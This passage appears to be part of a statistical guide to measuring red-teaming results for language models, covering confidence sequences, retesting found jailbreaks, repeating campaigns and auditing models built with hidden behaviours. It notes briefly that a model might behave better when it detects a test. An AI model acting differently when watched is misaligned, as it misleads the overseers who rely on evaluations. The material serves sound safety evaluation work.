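When a tester drops an attack family after three harmless responses, the debiased interval for that family shrinks to the single point 0%. A confidence sequence gives the same family an interval from 0 to 77%, which is about as much as three probes can establish. Confidence sequences don't require selection probabilities or a minimum number of probes, and they stay valid if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop, but their intervals are wider.

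### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails on fewer than 1% of probes from one family. If the true rate were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no failures in 299 independent probes would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. Seeing no failures in 299 probes therefore supports the claim at the 5% level. A test that allows one failure needs 473 probes.

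Each test is valid if the tester commits to it beforehand. A tester who plans 299 probes, sees one failure and carries on to 473 has two chances to pass. At a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of wrongly passing is 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it.

A tester who recomputes the Wald interval after every probe and keeps probing indefinitely will eventually get an interval that excludes the true failure rate. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the error of an average of independent outcomes eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard error.

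A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … such that

P(C_t contains the true rate for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

An ordinary interval has 95% coverage separately at each t. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence puts "for every t" inside the probability statement, so there is a 95% probability that the intervals at all t are correct together. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this is equivalent to 95% coverage at whatever moment the tester stops, even if the tester picks that moment afterwards by looking back through the log.

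### Betting against a failure rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such intervals from imaginary bets. Take the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each probe, bets that the response will be harmless. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, fair odds pay 1/99 of the stake for a harmless response, and a failure loses the stake. If the gambler stakes a fraction s of their current wealth, each probe multiplies that wealth by

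1 + s/99 after a harmless response, and 1 − s after a failure

With a true failure rate p, the expected multiplier is

(1 − p)·(1 + s/99) + p·(1 − s) = 1 + s·(1 − 100p)/99

This is 1 at p = 1% and below 1 at any higher rate. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to gain, even by adjusting s based on past results.

Ville's inequality turns this into a test. If a gambler's wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and never grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 20. Their expected final wealth is still at most 1, so the chance that they finish with at least 20 is at most 1 in 20. We can therefore reject the hypothesis at the 5% level whenever the wealth reaches 20.

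The stake determines how much of the gambler's money a failure takes. With s = 1, each clean probe multiplies the money by 100/99, and a single failure takes all of it, after which the test can never reject. Without failures, the gambler reaches 20 after ln 20/ln(100/99) = 298.1 probes, so the test rejects after 299, as the fixed test does.

With s = 1/2, the multipliers are 1.00505 and 0.5. Rejection now takes 595 clean probes (ln 20/ln 1.00505 = 594.7). Each failure halves the wealth, and recovering that loss takes about 138 more clean probes (ln 2/ln 1.00505).

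The gambler can also split the starting money between the two strategies, since the sum of two fair games is a fair game.

| Strategy | Clean probes needed with no failures | Clean probes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 299 | Cannot reject |
| Stake half | 595 | 733 |
| Half the money on each strategy | 352 | 870 |

If the true failure rate is p, wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake of 1 − 100p, so staking half is ideal when the rate is 0.5%. Even then, the test takes about 1,940 probes on average to reject the hypothesis. If the true rate is between 0.72% and 1%, a gambler who stakes half loses money in the long run, and the test will probably never reject the hypothesis even though it is false.

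In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to size the bets when testing robots, because each physical run is expensive. They prove that coverage holds for any bet the tester fixes before seeing the outcome, so a poor simulator widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. A red-teamer could use an earlier model's failure rates to size bets in the same way.

### From bets to an interval

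To get an interval, the tester runs a separate game for each candidate rate p and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet multiplied their starting money by 1/α. The interval excludes the true rate only if the gambler does this in a fair game, which has probability at most α.

For binary outcomes, one version has a simple formula. A gambler who believes that the rate is r, not p, can bet so that a failure multiplies their wealth by r/p and a harmless response multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − p). If p is correct, the expected multiplier is p·(r/p) + (1 − p)·(1 − r)/(1 − p) = 1. Now spread the starting unit evenly over all r between 0 and 1, an example of what statisticians call the method of mixtures. After x failures in n probes, the total wealth is

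∫ r^x·(1 − r)^(n−x) dr / [p^x·(1 − p)^(n−x)] = 1 / [(n + 1)·P(X = x | p)]

where P(X = x | p) is the binomial probability of x failures in n probes. The 95% confidence sequence therefore contains every p for which

(n + 1)·P(X = x | p) > 0.05

For no failures in three probes, the condition is 4·(1 − p)³ > 0.05, which gives the upper limit of 77%. For 24 failures in 200 probes, the interval runs from 5.6% to 21.3%, which is 1.7 times as wide as the Wald interval of 7.5% to 16.5%. That ratio is typical of a well-tuned confidence sequence. One of Howard and colleagues' constructions stays within twice the width of the ordinary interval as the sample grows 100,000-fold.

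### Adaptive choice among families

Bibaut and Kallus observe that, with separate families, adaptive selection and adaptive stopping are essentially the same problem. Each family can be pictured as having a stack of face-down cards that show the outcomes of its first probe, second probe and so on. If a family has a fixed failure rate, its cards are independent draws. The selection rule determines only how many cards the tester turns over and when, because it cannot change what is on them.

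A confidence sequence for family k covers the failure rate p_k at every possible number of probes at once, so it also covers p_k at N_k, the number the tester actually reaches. This holds whether probes are chosen by a bandit rule or by a human following hunches. It also holds if the tester stops at the first failure, even though that biases the observed failure rate upwards. The log needs only the number of probes and failures for each family.

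With K families, the tester can replace α by α/K in each confidence sequence. All K intervals then contain their true rates simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. For a single difference between two families, 97.5% confidence sequences with limits L₁, U₁ and L₂, U₂ give a 95% interval from L₁ − U₂ to U₁ − L₂. A tester who has K simultaneous intervals needs no further correction to report differences, stated mixtures of uses, or whichever family they choose for the headline, because all of these follow from the same K rates.

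Horal and colleagues' Thompson sampling run on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct illustrates these intervals for seven families, with an error rate of α/7 for each family. Code Completion failed in 105 of 121 probes, and its interval runs from 72% to 96%. Its Wilson interval runs from 80% to 92%. Security Events Exploit failed in 15 of 22 probes, and its interval of 31% to 93% overlaps most of Code Completion's 72% to 96%. Code Translation failed in both of its probes, which gives an interval of 5% to 100%. The two families that received no probes have intervals of 0% to 100%.

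The argument requires each family's failure rate to stay fixed, so it fails if the attacker learns during the test. If the rate is fixed, the tester can keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, and this intersection still has 95% coverage. The data may therefore show that the rate has changed, because an empty intersection means that either it has changed or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred.

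### The average over the probes actually sent

Human testers often write each prompt once and improvise the next, which leaves no families to count. A guarantee about the prompts they sent still survives. Let θ_t be the chance that the model fails on the prompt in round t, given everything that happened before the response. The error D_t = Y_t − θ_t has mean zero, and its possible values lie in a range of length 1. For such errors, Hoeffding's lemma states that, for any number λ,

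E[exp(λD_t − λ²/8) | history and prompt] ≤ 1

Multiplying these terms over T rounds gives another wealth process that does not grow on average. Its expected value is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality

P(Σ D_t ≥ x) ≤ exp(−λx + λ²T/8)

The best choice, λ = 4x/T, makes the right-hand side exp(−2x²/T). Setting this equal to α/2, doing the same for negative errors and dividing x by T gives the result. With probability at least 1 − α, the average of θ_1, …, θ_T lies within

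√(ln(2/α)/(2T))

of the observed failure rate.

For 1,000 probes, Hoeffding's bound gives an interval of ±4.3 percentage points. A tester who records 100 failures can report that the prompts they sent had an average failure probability between 5.7% and 14.3%. The Wald interval at a 10% rate is narrower, at ±1.9 points. A factor of 1.67 in the difference arises because Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while the variance at a 10% rate is 0.09. The remaining factor of 1.39 comes from bounding the chance of a large error instead of approximating it with a normal distribution.

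The bound requires the tester to fix T in advance and count every probe. It does not require a record of how the tester chose, and it allows the attacker to learn or the developer to update the model halfway through. Howard and colleagues treat the same target, which they call the average conditional expectation, and provide versions for free stopping. One has the half-width

(1/t)·√((t/4 + ρ)·ln[(t/4 + ρ)/(α²ρ)])

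where t is the number of probes so far and ρ sets the sample size at which the sequence is tightest. The table uses ρ = 30, which suits about 1,000 probes.

| Probes | Wald, 10% failure rate | Number of probes fixed in advance | Any stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±13.6 points | ±19.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±4.3 points | ±4.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.6 points | ±1.4 points | ±1.6 points |

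At 1,000 probes, the freedom to stop at any time adds only half a point to the margin of error. But the tester has to choose ρ before the test, and the table shows how much wider the interval is if the test stops far earlier than planned. When failures are rare, a version that estimates the variance from the data gives narrower intervals. For 10,000 probes with a 2% failure rate, its margin is about ±0.7 points.

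The target depends on the sequence of prompts the tester sent. For Zymet and colleagues' two runs against Llama-3-70B, the bound gives 7.4% to 10.1% for random composition and 43.6% to 46.4% for adaptive selection. Neither interval applies to prompts that nobody sent, and a second tester with the same budget could get a very different average.

The interval also accounts only for randomness in the responses. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, and the judge always scores that answer the same way, every θ_t is 0 or 1. The average of θ_t over the probes sent then equals the observed failure rate, so an interval around it adds no information.

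### CELEUS

Two 2026 papers apply confidence sequences to language models, using items drawn adaptively from a fixed bank. Both methods require recorded selection probabilities because they estimate the mean over the whole bank, not just over the items drawn.

*CELEUS* (2026) draws without replacement from a bank of N items, each with a fixed loss z_j between 0 and 1. Before the evaluation, a small surrogate model supplies a guess g_j for every item. In round t, the evaluator draws item i with probability q_t(i) and computes the score

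(1/N)·[Σ z_j over items already evaluated + Σ g_j over the rest] + (z_i − g_i)/(N·q_t(i))

Given the history, the expected score is the true mean of the bank, so the evaluator can bet on the score as in the games above. The selection rule favours items where the surrogate seems likely to be wrong, but every remaining item keeps at least 40% of its probability under uniform sampling.

The main experiments evaluated models of 67 to 72 billion parameters and one mixture of eight 7-billion-parameter experts. They used 7- or 8-billion-parameter models as surrogates. The evaluator stopped when the 95% interval was five points wide. The table gives the median number of evaluated items.

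| Benchmark | Items in bank | Standard betting interval, uniform sampling | CELEUS without guesses, uniform sampling | Full CELEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method needed 54% to 62% fewer items than the standard betting interval. Much of the saving appears without guesses or adaptive selection, and adding both saves a further 18% to 37%.

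On synthetic data, with a nominal miss rate of 5%, CELEUS's intervals missed the true value in 2.1% of runs, while those of an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it in 16.1%. Cer-Eval divides the bank into groups using the same results it later uses to compute its interval.

In an experiment on safety, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct continued 99,442 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored each continuation for toxicity. CELEUS needed a median of 529 evaluations to produce an interval five percentage points wide, 29% fewer than the 745.5 needed by the standard betting interval. This may overstate the saving, because the experimenters picked the method's minimum selection probability after trying five settings on the same data. The interval is also wider than the mean toxicity of 4.7% and too coarse to show that a low rate is below, say, 1%.

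CELEUS mainly reduces the number of labels needed, which suits red-teams that pay people to judge responses. In the benchmark experiments, its selection rule used the large model's outputs on the entire bank, so the evaluator still had to run the model on every item. With a fast automated judge, the simpler method can be faster overall. Once the outputs and guesses were available, CELEUS saved time only if each label took longer than one to three milliseconds to obtain.

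The intervals are also meant to cover the mean of a wider population, not just the mean over the bank. They treat the items as independent draws from that population and add a margin of √(ln(2/0.025)/(2N)) on each side. The margin is 0.6 points for SST-2, but it would be 6.6 points for a bank of 500 attack prompts, even if the evaluator tested all 500. Because attack prompts are rarely a random sample of any population, a red team would usually do better to drop the margin and report an interval for the bank's mean.

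### Efficient Sequential Evaluation

Hsu and Shekhar study the same problem. Like Wu and colleagues, they use a factor model fitted to earlier models' results, and they compare two ways of betting. The first bets on an augmented inverse-probability score. The second compares two predictions for each outcome, one from the factor model and one from the closest set of question probabilities whose average equals the candidate value. Its wealth multiplier is the ratio of the observed outcome's probabilities under the two predictions.

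If the factor model's predictions are correct, the ratio method maximizes the average growth rate of log wealth under a given sampling rule. Wrong predictions slow this growth directly, but they affect the first method only through the variance of the score, so the first method is more robust for an unfamiliar model. Coverage doesn't depend on the predictions for either method.

The first method is the one that needed far more draws with active sampling. Its bets have to shrink with the smallest selection probability in the bank, h, because wealth must never become negative. Against a candidate value m, the largest allowed bet in the upward direction is

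1/(m + 1/(N·h))

For m = 10%, the limit is 0.91 under uniform sampling, where N·h = 1. If a rule spreads only 5% of its probability evenly and gives some questions nothing more, N·h is 0.05 and the limit falls to 0.05, so the gambler's maximum bet is 18 times smaller. The same possibility of large scores made the Azuma-Hoeffding interval useless, with a half-width of 1.57.

The experiments used banks of 500 synthetic questions and required widths between 5 and 15 points. For the practical versions, Hsu and Shekhar simulated five kinds of new model, some close to the historical ones and some very different, with 16 runs for each setting. The first method with uniform sampling was competitive in all five, so the paper doesn't report a major saving like that of CELEUS. Sixteen runs are also too few to establish small differences between rules.

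Both papers compute their intervals by testing a finite grid of candidate values, although their theorems cover every value between 0 and 1. The grid can miss a narrow set of values that the test would not reject, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that their grid version is not strictly valid in general. *CELEUS* includes a remedy, not used in its experiments, that rejects the whole cell between two grid points only when every value inside can be ruled out.

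### Are the intervals too wide?

Bibaut and Kallus object that exact confidence sequences "tend to be very wide in practice". A sequence protects against every possible stopping rule, including one designed to stop when the interval is most likely to miss the true failure rate, but most testers don't use such a rule. For a test that always ends at 200 probes, the 95% mixture interval has about 99.9% coverage at a 12% failure rate, so it is wider than the tester needs.

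If the tester stops exactly when the sequence rejects a hypothesis, that stopping rule is the worst case the sequence guards against, and a well-tuned sequence wastes almost none of its error allowance. For example, in the half-stake bet against a 1% failure rate, if the true rate is exactly 1%, the gambler's wealth either reaches 20 or shrinks toward zero. Each clean probe raises it by only 0.5%, so it is between 20 and 20.1 when it crosses 20. Since the expected final wealth is 1, the chance of crossing is between 1/20.1 and 1/20, or 4.98% to 5%, which is almost the entire error allowance.

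The reply applies to a developer who keeps probing until the evidence shows that the failure rate is below 1%. But a developer who stops when the budget runs out and wants the narrowest interval for each family will usually do better with a method that relies on a stable selection rule or recorded probabilities, provided that the method's assumptions hold.

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) constructs approximate sequences, which replace the exact guarantee with a large-sample one. Their width depends on the variance of the data, as in the Wald interval, and they also work for weighted estimates for which exact sequences are hard to construct. Bibaut and Kallus describe a version that requires coverage only after a chosen number of observations. Both are less reliable when failures are rare, because the normal approximation is again poor when a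 family has produced only a few. An exact betting test remains valid even for a family that has produced no failures.

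## Open-ended campaigns: retesting and replication

When human testers or language-model attackers invent a new prompt for every probe, no attack family repeats, so there is nothing to weight or debias. An interval based on the log alone covers only the average failure rate over the probes sent. To learn more, the tester has to collect new data by retesting the prompts that worked, repeating the whole campaign, or sending a random sample of prompts alongside the search.

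### Retesting what the search found

Suppose a tester tries each of 50 candidate prompts 20 times, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. A single prompt produces at most four failures with probability 95.7%, so the probability that all 50 do is 0.957⁵⁰, or 11%. In the other 89% of searches, the prompt with the most failures has an observed failure rate of at least 25%. Across all searches, the highest observed rate averages 27%.

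Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable for the prompt that produces the most failures in a search. The 95% Wilson interval excludes the true rate of 10% whenever a prompt produces five or more failures in 20 tries, so the top prompt's interval misses the true rate in 89% of searches. The Clopper-Pearson interval excludes 10% only at six or more failures, so it misses in 43% of searches.

To correct this, the tester sets aside the search results for the best prompt and tries that prompt again. The model should fail about ten times in 100 fresh attempts, and ten failures give a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. The choice of prompt depended only on the search, so the new attempts are independent trials with one failure rate. The interval is valid however the tester searched, even if the tester kept no log.

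Selection bias can return in two ways. If the tester adds the original 20 attempts to the 100 new ones, the average observed rate rises to 12.9%. If they retest five such prompts and report only the highest result, that result averages about 13.6%. Using a 99% interval for each of the five prompts corrects for selecting the highest result.

Retesting matters even more when the tester has tried each prompt only once, because every prompt that elicited a failure then has an observed failure rate of 100%. Suppose 90% of a tester's prompts elicit a failure 1% of the time and the other 10% do so half the time. The prompts that elicit a failure on their first attempt have an average true failure rate of 43%, and about one in seven of them has a true rate of only 1%.

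*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "reproducibility rate", which measures whether a vulnerability can be triggered again in independent trials. A yes-or-no version of this check depends heavily on the number of attempts. A prompt with a 10% failure rate produces no failures in ten retries 35% of the time, and a tester could then discard a real weakness as irreproducible. Reporting the failure rate with a confidence interval avoids this problem.

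The tester also has to decide what to repeat. Replaying a ten-turn conversation word for word estimates the model's failure rate on that script. If the tester adapts to the new replies, the retest estimates how well the method works when that tester uses it. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information, and the tester needs new wordings or new harmful requests.

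*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) runs automated attackers' searches on one set of items and scores each search's best attack on a separate set of 60 items per task. To construct intervals, it redraws the searches as well as the test items 10,000 times, because another search would have ended with a different best attack. The intervals apply only to the three kinds of attacker in the study.

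### Checking the verdicts

A retest can reproduce a judge's mistakes as well as the model's failures. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that common pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless responses. If 5% of attempts really succeed, the share of flagged responses that are real is

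0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%

If the scorer's errors were independent, a second positive verdict would raise this to 32%. But a model that quotes the phrase once will probably quote it again, so the same false alarm can recur in every retest. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) found that 70% to 90% of their automated red-teamer's findings were false positives. They counted an attack as verified only if malicious text came immediately before a dangerous action and the action succeeded. A retest needs a similarly strict check or a human to read the responses.

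### Held-out data and conditional likelihood

Nie and colleagues prove that adaptive sampling biases observed rates downwards, and they test two corrections. One is to hold out data during the search. Each time the sampling rule selects an option, the tester takes two samples from it. Only the first is used to guide later selections, and only the second is used to estimate the rate. The held-out samples never influence the search, so their average is unbiased.

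Holding out data throughout the search is wasteful if the tester only wants to know about the best prompt. With 1,000 attempts and 50 prompts, each prompt gets ten search attempts and ten held-out ones, so the best prompt's interval rests on ten outcomes. If the tester instead runs 18 attempts on each prompt and then 100 more on the winner, the interval rests on 100. Held-out data are more useful to a tester who wants unbiased estimates for all the prompts, including those dropped during the search.

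The other correction, the conditional maximum likelihood estimator, keeps all the data and accounts for the selection rule. It chooses the failure rates that maximise

P(outcomes and choices | rates) / P(choices | rates)

The denominator removes the evidence that the rule has already used to choose probes. In the earlier test with three probes, the third probe goes to family 2 only if family 1 starts with a harmless response and family 2 with a failure. Once we condition on that choice, the first two outcomes are certain, so only the third probe still carries information.

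Nie and colleagues keep more of the information by adding random noise to the rule's scores before each choice, so that a choice no longer reveals the outcomes exactly. The noise also makes the calculation easier and ensures that the estimates converge to the true values as the sample grows.

In simulations with 8 to 40 draws, the conditional estimator left between 2% and 18% of the original bias. Its mean squared error was 40% to 99% of the plain mean's, while the error from using held-out data was 101% to 135% of the plain mean's. These results measure the accuracy of estimates, not the coverage of intervals. The conditional estimator requires a known selection rule, a model of the outcomes, and noise added during the test. A tester who improvises can provide none of these, but can easily run a fresh batch of probes afterwards.

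### Repeating the whole campaign

Retesting cannot help when a search finds nothing, and it doesn't show what another tester would have found. To measure that, evaluators can estimate the chance that a new campaign with the same method and budget finds at least one failure. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many probes it contains.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for counting dependent observations as if they were independent. It recommends computing standard errors at the level where experimental conditions are independently redrawn. In red-teaming, that level is the campaign if each one starts with a new operator or random seed and no access to earlier results.

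The Clopper-Pearson interval then applies to the number of successful campaigns. If none of 20 campaigns finds a failure, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. To bring the limit below 5%, a developer needs 59 campaigns that find no failure. If five of 20 succeed, the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 9% to 49%.

A campaign may stop at its first confirmed failure, because it then counts as a success, but a campaign without one must use its whole budget. The number of campaigns must be fixed in advance. A developer who might add more after seeing the results can instead use the earlier mixture confidence sequence, treating each campaign as a trial. After 20 campaigns without a confirmed failure, its upper limit is 26%.

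The same approach works for average failure rates. Suppose ten campaigns of 100 probes each have failure rates that average 20%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points between campaigns. A t-interval based on the ten rates gives 20% ± 5.7 points for the procedure's expected rate. A Wald interval that treats all 1,000 probes as independent gives only ± 2.5 points, because it omits most of the variation between campaigns.

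This method makes no assumptions about what happens inside a campaign, so the attacker can learn, invent new kinds of prompt and change strategy. Most of the earlier methods allow none of this. However, each campaign yields only one observation.

### Variation between campaigns

Bhatt and colleagues' results show how misleading a single campaign can be. They adapted a search algorithm called Go-Explore to attack an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and ran two versions with five random seeds each. One version averaged 1.8 findings per run with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other averaged 4.6 with a standard deviation of 6.0. A rough t-interval for the second average extends from below zero to 12.

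Seed 42 produced 16 of the second version's 23 findings, and the other four seeds averaged 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues report that, in a separate test using only seed 42, adding rewards cut the findings from 16 to 1, a fall of 94%. But 1 is close to the other seeds' average, so much of the apparent fall may come from an unusually lucky baseline run.

Software testers faced this problem earlier with fuzzing, which feeds a program randomly altered inputs and builds on those that produce interesting behaviour. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) compared two fuzzers, AFL and AFLFast. On one program, a single AFL run found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and a single AFLFast run found about 800. But over 30 runs, the median was 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three-fifths of the 32 fuzzing papers Klees and colleagues reviewed appeared to compare single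 runs.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem. *The Unbearable Randomness of Fuzzing*, by Zhang, Malmain and colleagues, explains that small differences in execution time can lead a fuzzer to pick different inputs, after which two runs with the same seed diverge. Even if a fixed seed reproduced a run exactly, the copy would add no information about what runs with other seeds would find.

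One long campaign without findings cannot replace repeated campaigns. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for non-adaptive testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in an adaptive campaign. The chance of finding a particular error rises as the search learns, so a tester who relies on those estimators may stop far too early. Similarly, 20 unsuccessful campaigns of 100 probes each do not give an upper bound on the success rate of 1,000-probe campaigns.

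*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests using a correction from ecology, where researchers who follow clusters of a species weight their observations with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. The estimator is a form of inverse probability weighting, so it needs selection probabilities that an improvising tester doesn't have.

### Which operators and which instructions

The success rate describes the whole procedure, including the people who carry it out. Suppose four operators run five campaigns each and find nothing. If each operator either always succeeds or always fails, the 20 campaigns contain only four independent results, and the upper limit on the chance that a new operator succeeds is 53%, not the 13.9% that 20 independent results would give. Having 20 different operators run one campaign each avoids this problem.

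*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the instructions in automated red-teaming changed both the attacks and the harms they revealed. A replication should therefore use the same instructions as the original campaign. If the developer wants a rate that averages over several sets of instructions, each campaign should instead draw one set at random.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large bug-bounty programme at Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries against the final safeguard, or 0.005 per thousand. An earlier test of an older safeguard found 13 in 695,000, or 0.019 per thousand. Even if discoveries occurred independently at a constant rate per query, the 95% interval for the final safeguard would run from 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older safeguard's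 rate. The rewards and half of the target questions also changed between the two tests.

In tests of an intermediate version, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight target questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. A confidence interval based on the participants' campaigns would not have applied to these experts, however many participants there were.

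Cunningham and colleagues do not divide the 1,736 hours spent on the final system into separate campaigns of equal length, so the published total doesn't support an upper limit on the chance that a 30-hour campaign succeeds. The one successful attack took 30 hours to find. If the total had consisted of about 58 independent campaigns of that length, with one success, the 95% upper limit would be 7.9%.

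### What an unsuccessful campaign says about safety

An upper limit on a campaign's chance of success is reassuring only if the same campaign would have succeeded against an unsafe model. Kaur makes this precise with two probabilities: q₁, the chance that the procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent campaigns without a finding, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

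[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur measures the strength of this evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. Each campaign contributes

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 1/9, so one unsuccessful campaign provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If the model was equally likely to be acceptable or unsafe before the campaign, the probability that it is unsafe falls to 10%. If a fixed benchmark elicits harm on 0.1% of prompts from unsafe models and 0.05% from acceptable ones, it takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses to provide the same evidence.

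With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the ratio is 2/3, and five unsuccessful campaigns contribute only 2.92 bits. The attacker is as effective against unsafe models as before, but it now also succeeds against most acceptable ones. A high attack success rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a failed attack should reassure anyone. These probabilities are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of real procedures.

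To estimate q₁, a developer needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the problem. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator audit each one 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

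The rates for individual models varied much more. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigator found in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 15 of 16 with either of two added tools. If the procedure never raised a false alarm, an unsuccessful audit with ordinary chat would lower the odds that a similar model has this bias by only 6%. An unsuccessful audit with either tool would lower them 16-fold. With only 16 runs, however, the confidence interval for the 15 of 16 rate extends from 70% to 99.8%, and at its lower end the odds would fall only about threefold.

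A positive control may also be easier to catch than the model under test. Although the easiest and hardest types of model had the same set of hidden behaviours, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all tools. Kaur adds that a model might behave better when it detects a test, which would make q₁ too optimistic.

Estimating q₀ is harder still, because the developer needs models known to be acceptable. An upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation, since it gives a lower limit on κ. In *AuditBench*, the investigator makes ten guesses per run, so some hits could be luck. Runs on models without the behaviour would show how often that happens.

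Human audits are also difficult to repeat. Sheshadri and colleagues note that auditors who have learned the answer cannot take the same test again, so each replication needs new people.

### Are a hundred adaptive probes one trial?

Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each in response to the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. This is right for claims about what the procedure would find, because an early discovery can shape all the later probes, and the log contains only one example of how a campaign can unfold.

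The rule is too strict for other targets. An interval can be valid even when probes are neither independent nor identically distributed, so Kaur's argument that adaptive probes lack both properties does not justify the rule for these targets. When all families have the same failure rate, the probes are in fact independent trials of that rate, although they form only one campaign.

Recorded random selection also lets a tester learn about a family's failure rate from a single campaign. In the earlier example of square-root weights, a family's selection probability fell from 50% to 10% halfway through the test. With 100 rounds, that design estimates the family's rate about as precisely as

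(50·√0.5 + 50·√0.1)² / 100 = 26

independent probes from the family. This requires the family's failure rate to stay fixed, which Kaur's rule does not.

A valid method can still be imprecise. In Nie and colleagues' short simulations with epsilon-greedy, inverse probability weighting was unbiased, but its mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the plain mean. A hundred adaptive probes can therefore provide as much information as anywhere from one to a hundred trials, depending on the target rate and on what the tester recorded.

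### A random sample beside the search

Neither retesting nor replication estimates how often the model fails on ordinary requests. To estimate that rate, the tester can reserve part of the budget for prompts drawn at random from a prompt bank or logged use. The following example uses a total of 1,000 probes.

| Part of the budget | Result | 95% interval | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts drawn at random from a bank | No failures | 0 to 1.0% (one-sided) | The average failure rate over the bank is low |
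| 600 improvised probes | 12 failures | None needed | The model can fail in these ways |
| 100 fresh attempts with one of the 12 prompts | 40 failures | 31% to 50% | This exploit works reliably |

The results are compatible. If prompts like the exploit make up 0.1% of the bank and fail 40% of the time, they add only 0.04 percentage points to the average failure rate. A random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of containing none of them. Pooling all 1,000 probes would give a failure rate of 5.2%, which estimates neither the bank's failure rate nor the exploit's.

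The whole search counts as one successful campaign. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for one success in one trial runs from 2.5% to 100%, so this design gives almost no information about how often another tester would succeed.

The tester has to fix the size of the random sample in advance and count every prompt in it, including the uninteresting ones. The tester may use the sample's results to guide the search, because this cannot change outcomes already recorded. But the tester must not add prompts from the search to the sample, or extend the sample because its results look good.

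A confidence interval describes only the kind of prompts that were sampled. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. A random sample from either benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use. The queries are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attackers' prompts.

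Cunningham and colleagues used separate data for two such claims. They measured resistance to attack with the bounty programme, then ran the final safeguard on a month of real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries. The traffic figure estimates the burden on ordinary users, which the bounty programme could not measure because its participants were trying to test the safeguard's limits.

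## Checking and reporting an interval

Methods for adaptive data rely on conditions that a tester can only partly check from a finished log, such as a sample large enough for a normal approximation. If the selection rule is a program, the tester can measure coverage directly by running it on simulated models with known failure rates.

### Simulating the whole campaign

The tester assigns each attack family a failure rate and lets the real selection code choose the families. Each response from the AI model is replaced with a random pass or failure, drawn at the family's assigned rate. The tester then runs the simulated log through the same analysis code as the real one. After 10,000 simulated campaigns, the share of intervals that contain the assigned rate estimates the coverage. If 9,310 of them do, coverage is 93.1% with a standard error of 0.25 points, so chance does not explain the shortfall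 from 95%.

Coverage depends on the true failure rates, which nobody knows, so the tester has to try several sets of them:

- the rates observed in the real campaign
- all families tied at one rate
- one family ahead of the others by about one standard error
- some families at 1% or 0.1%

The lowest coverage among these settings matters more than the average. The tester should also count separately how often the true failure rate falls above the interval and how often it falls below, because a claim that a model is safe depends only on the upper limit.

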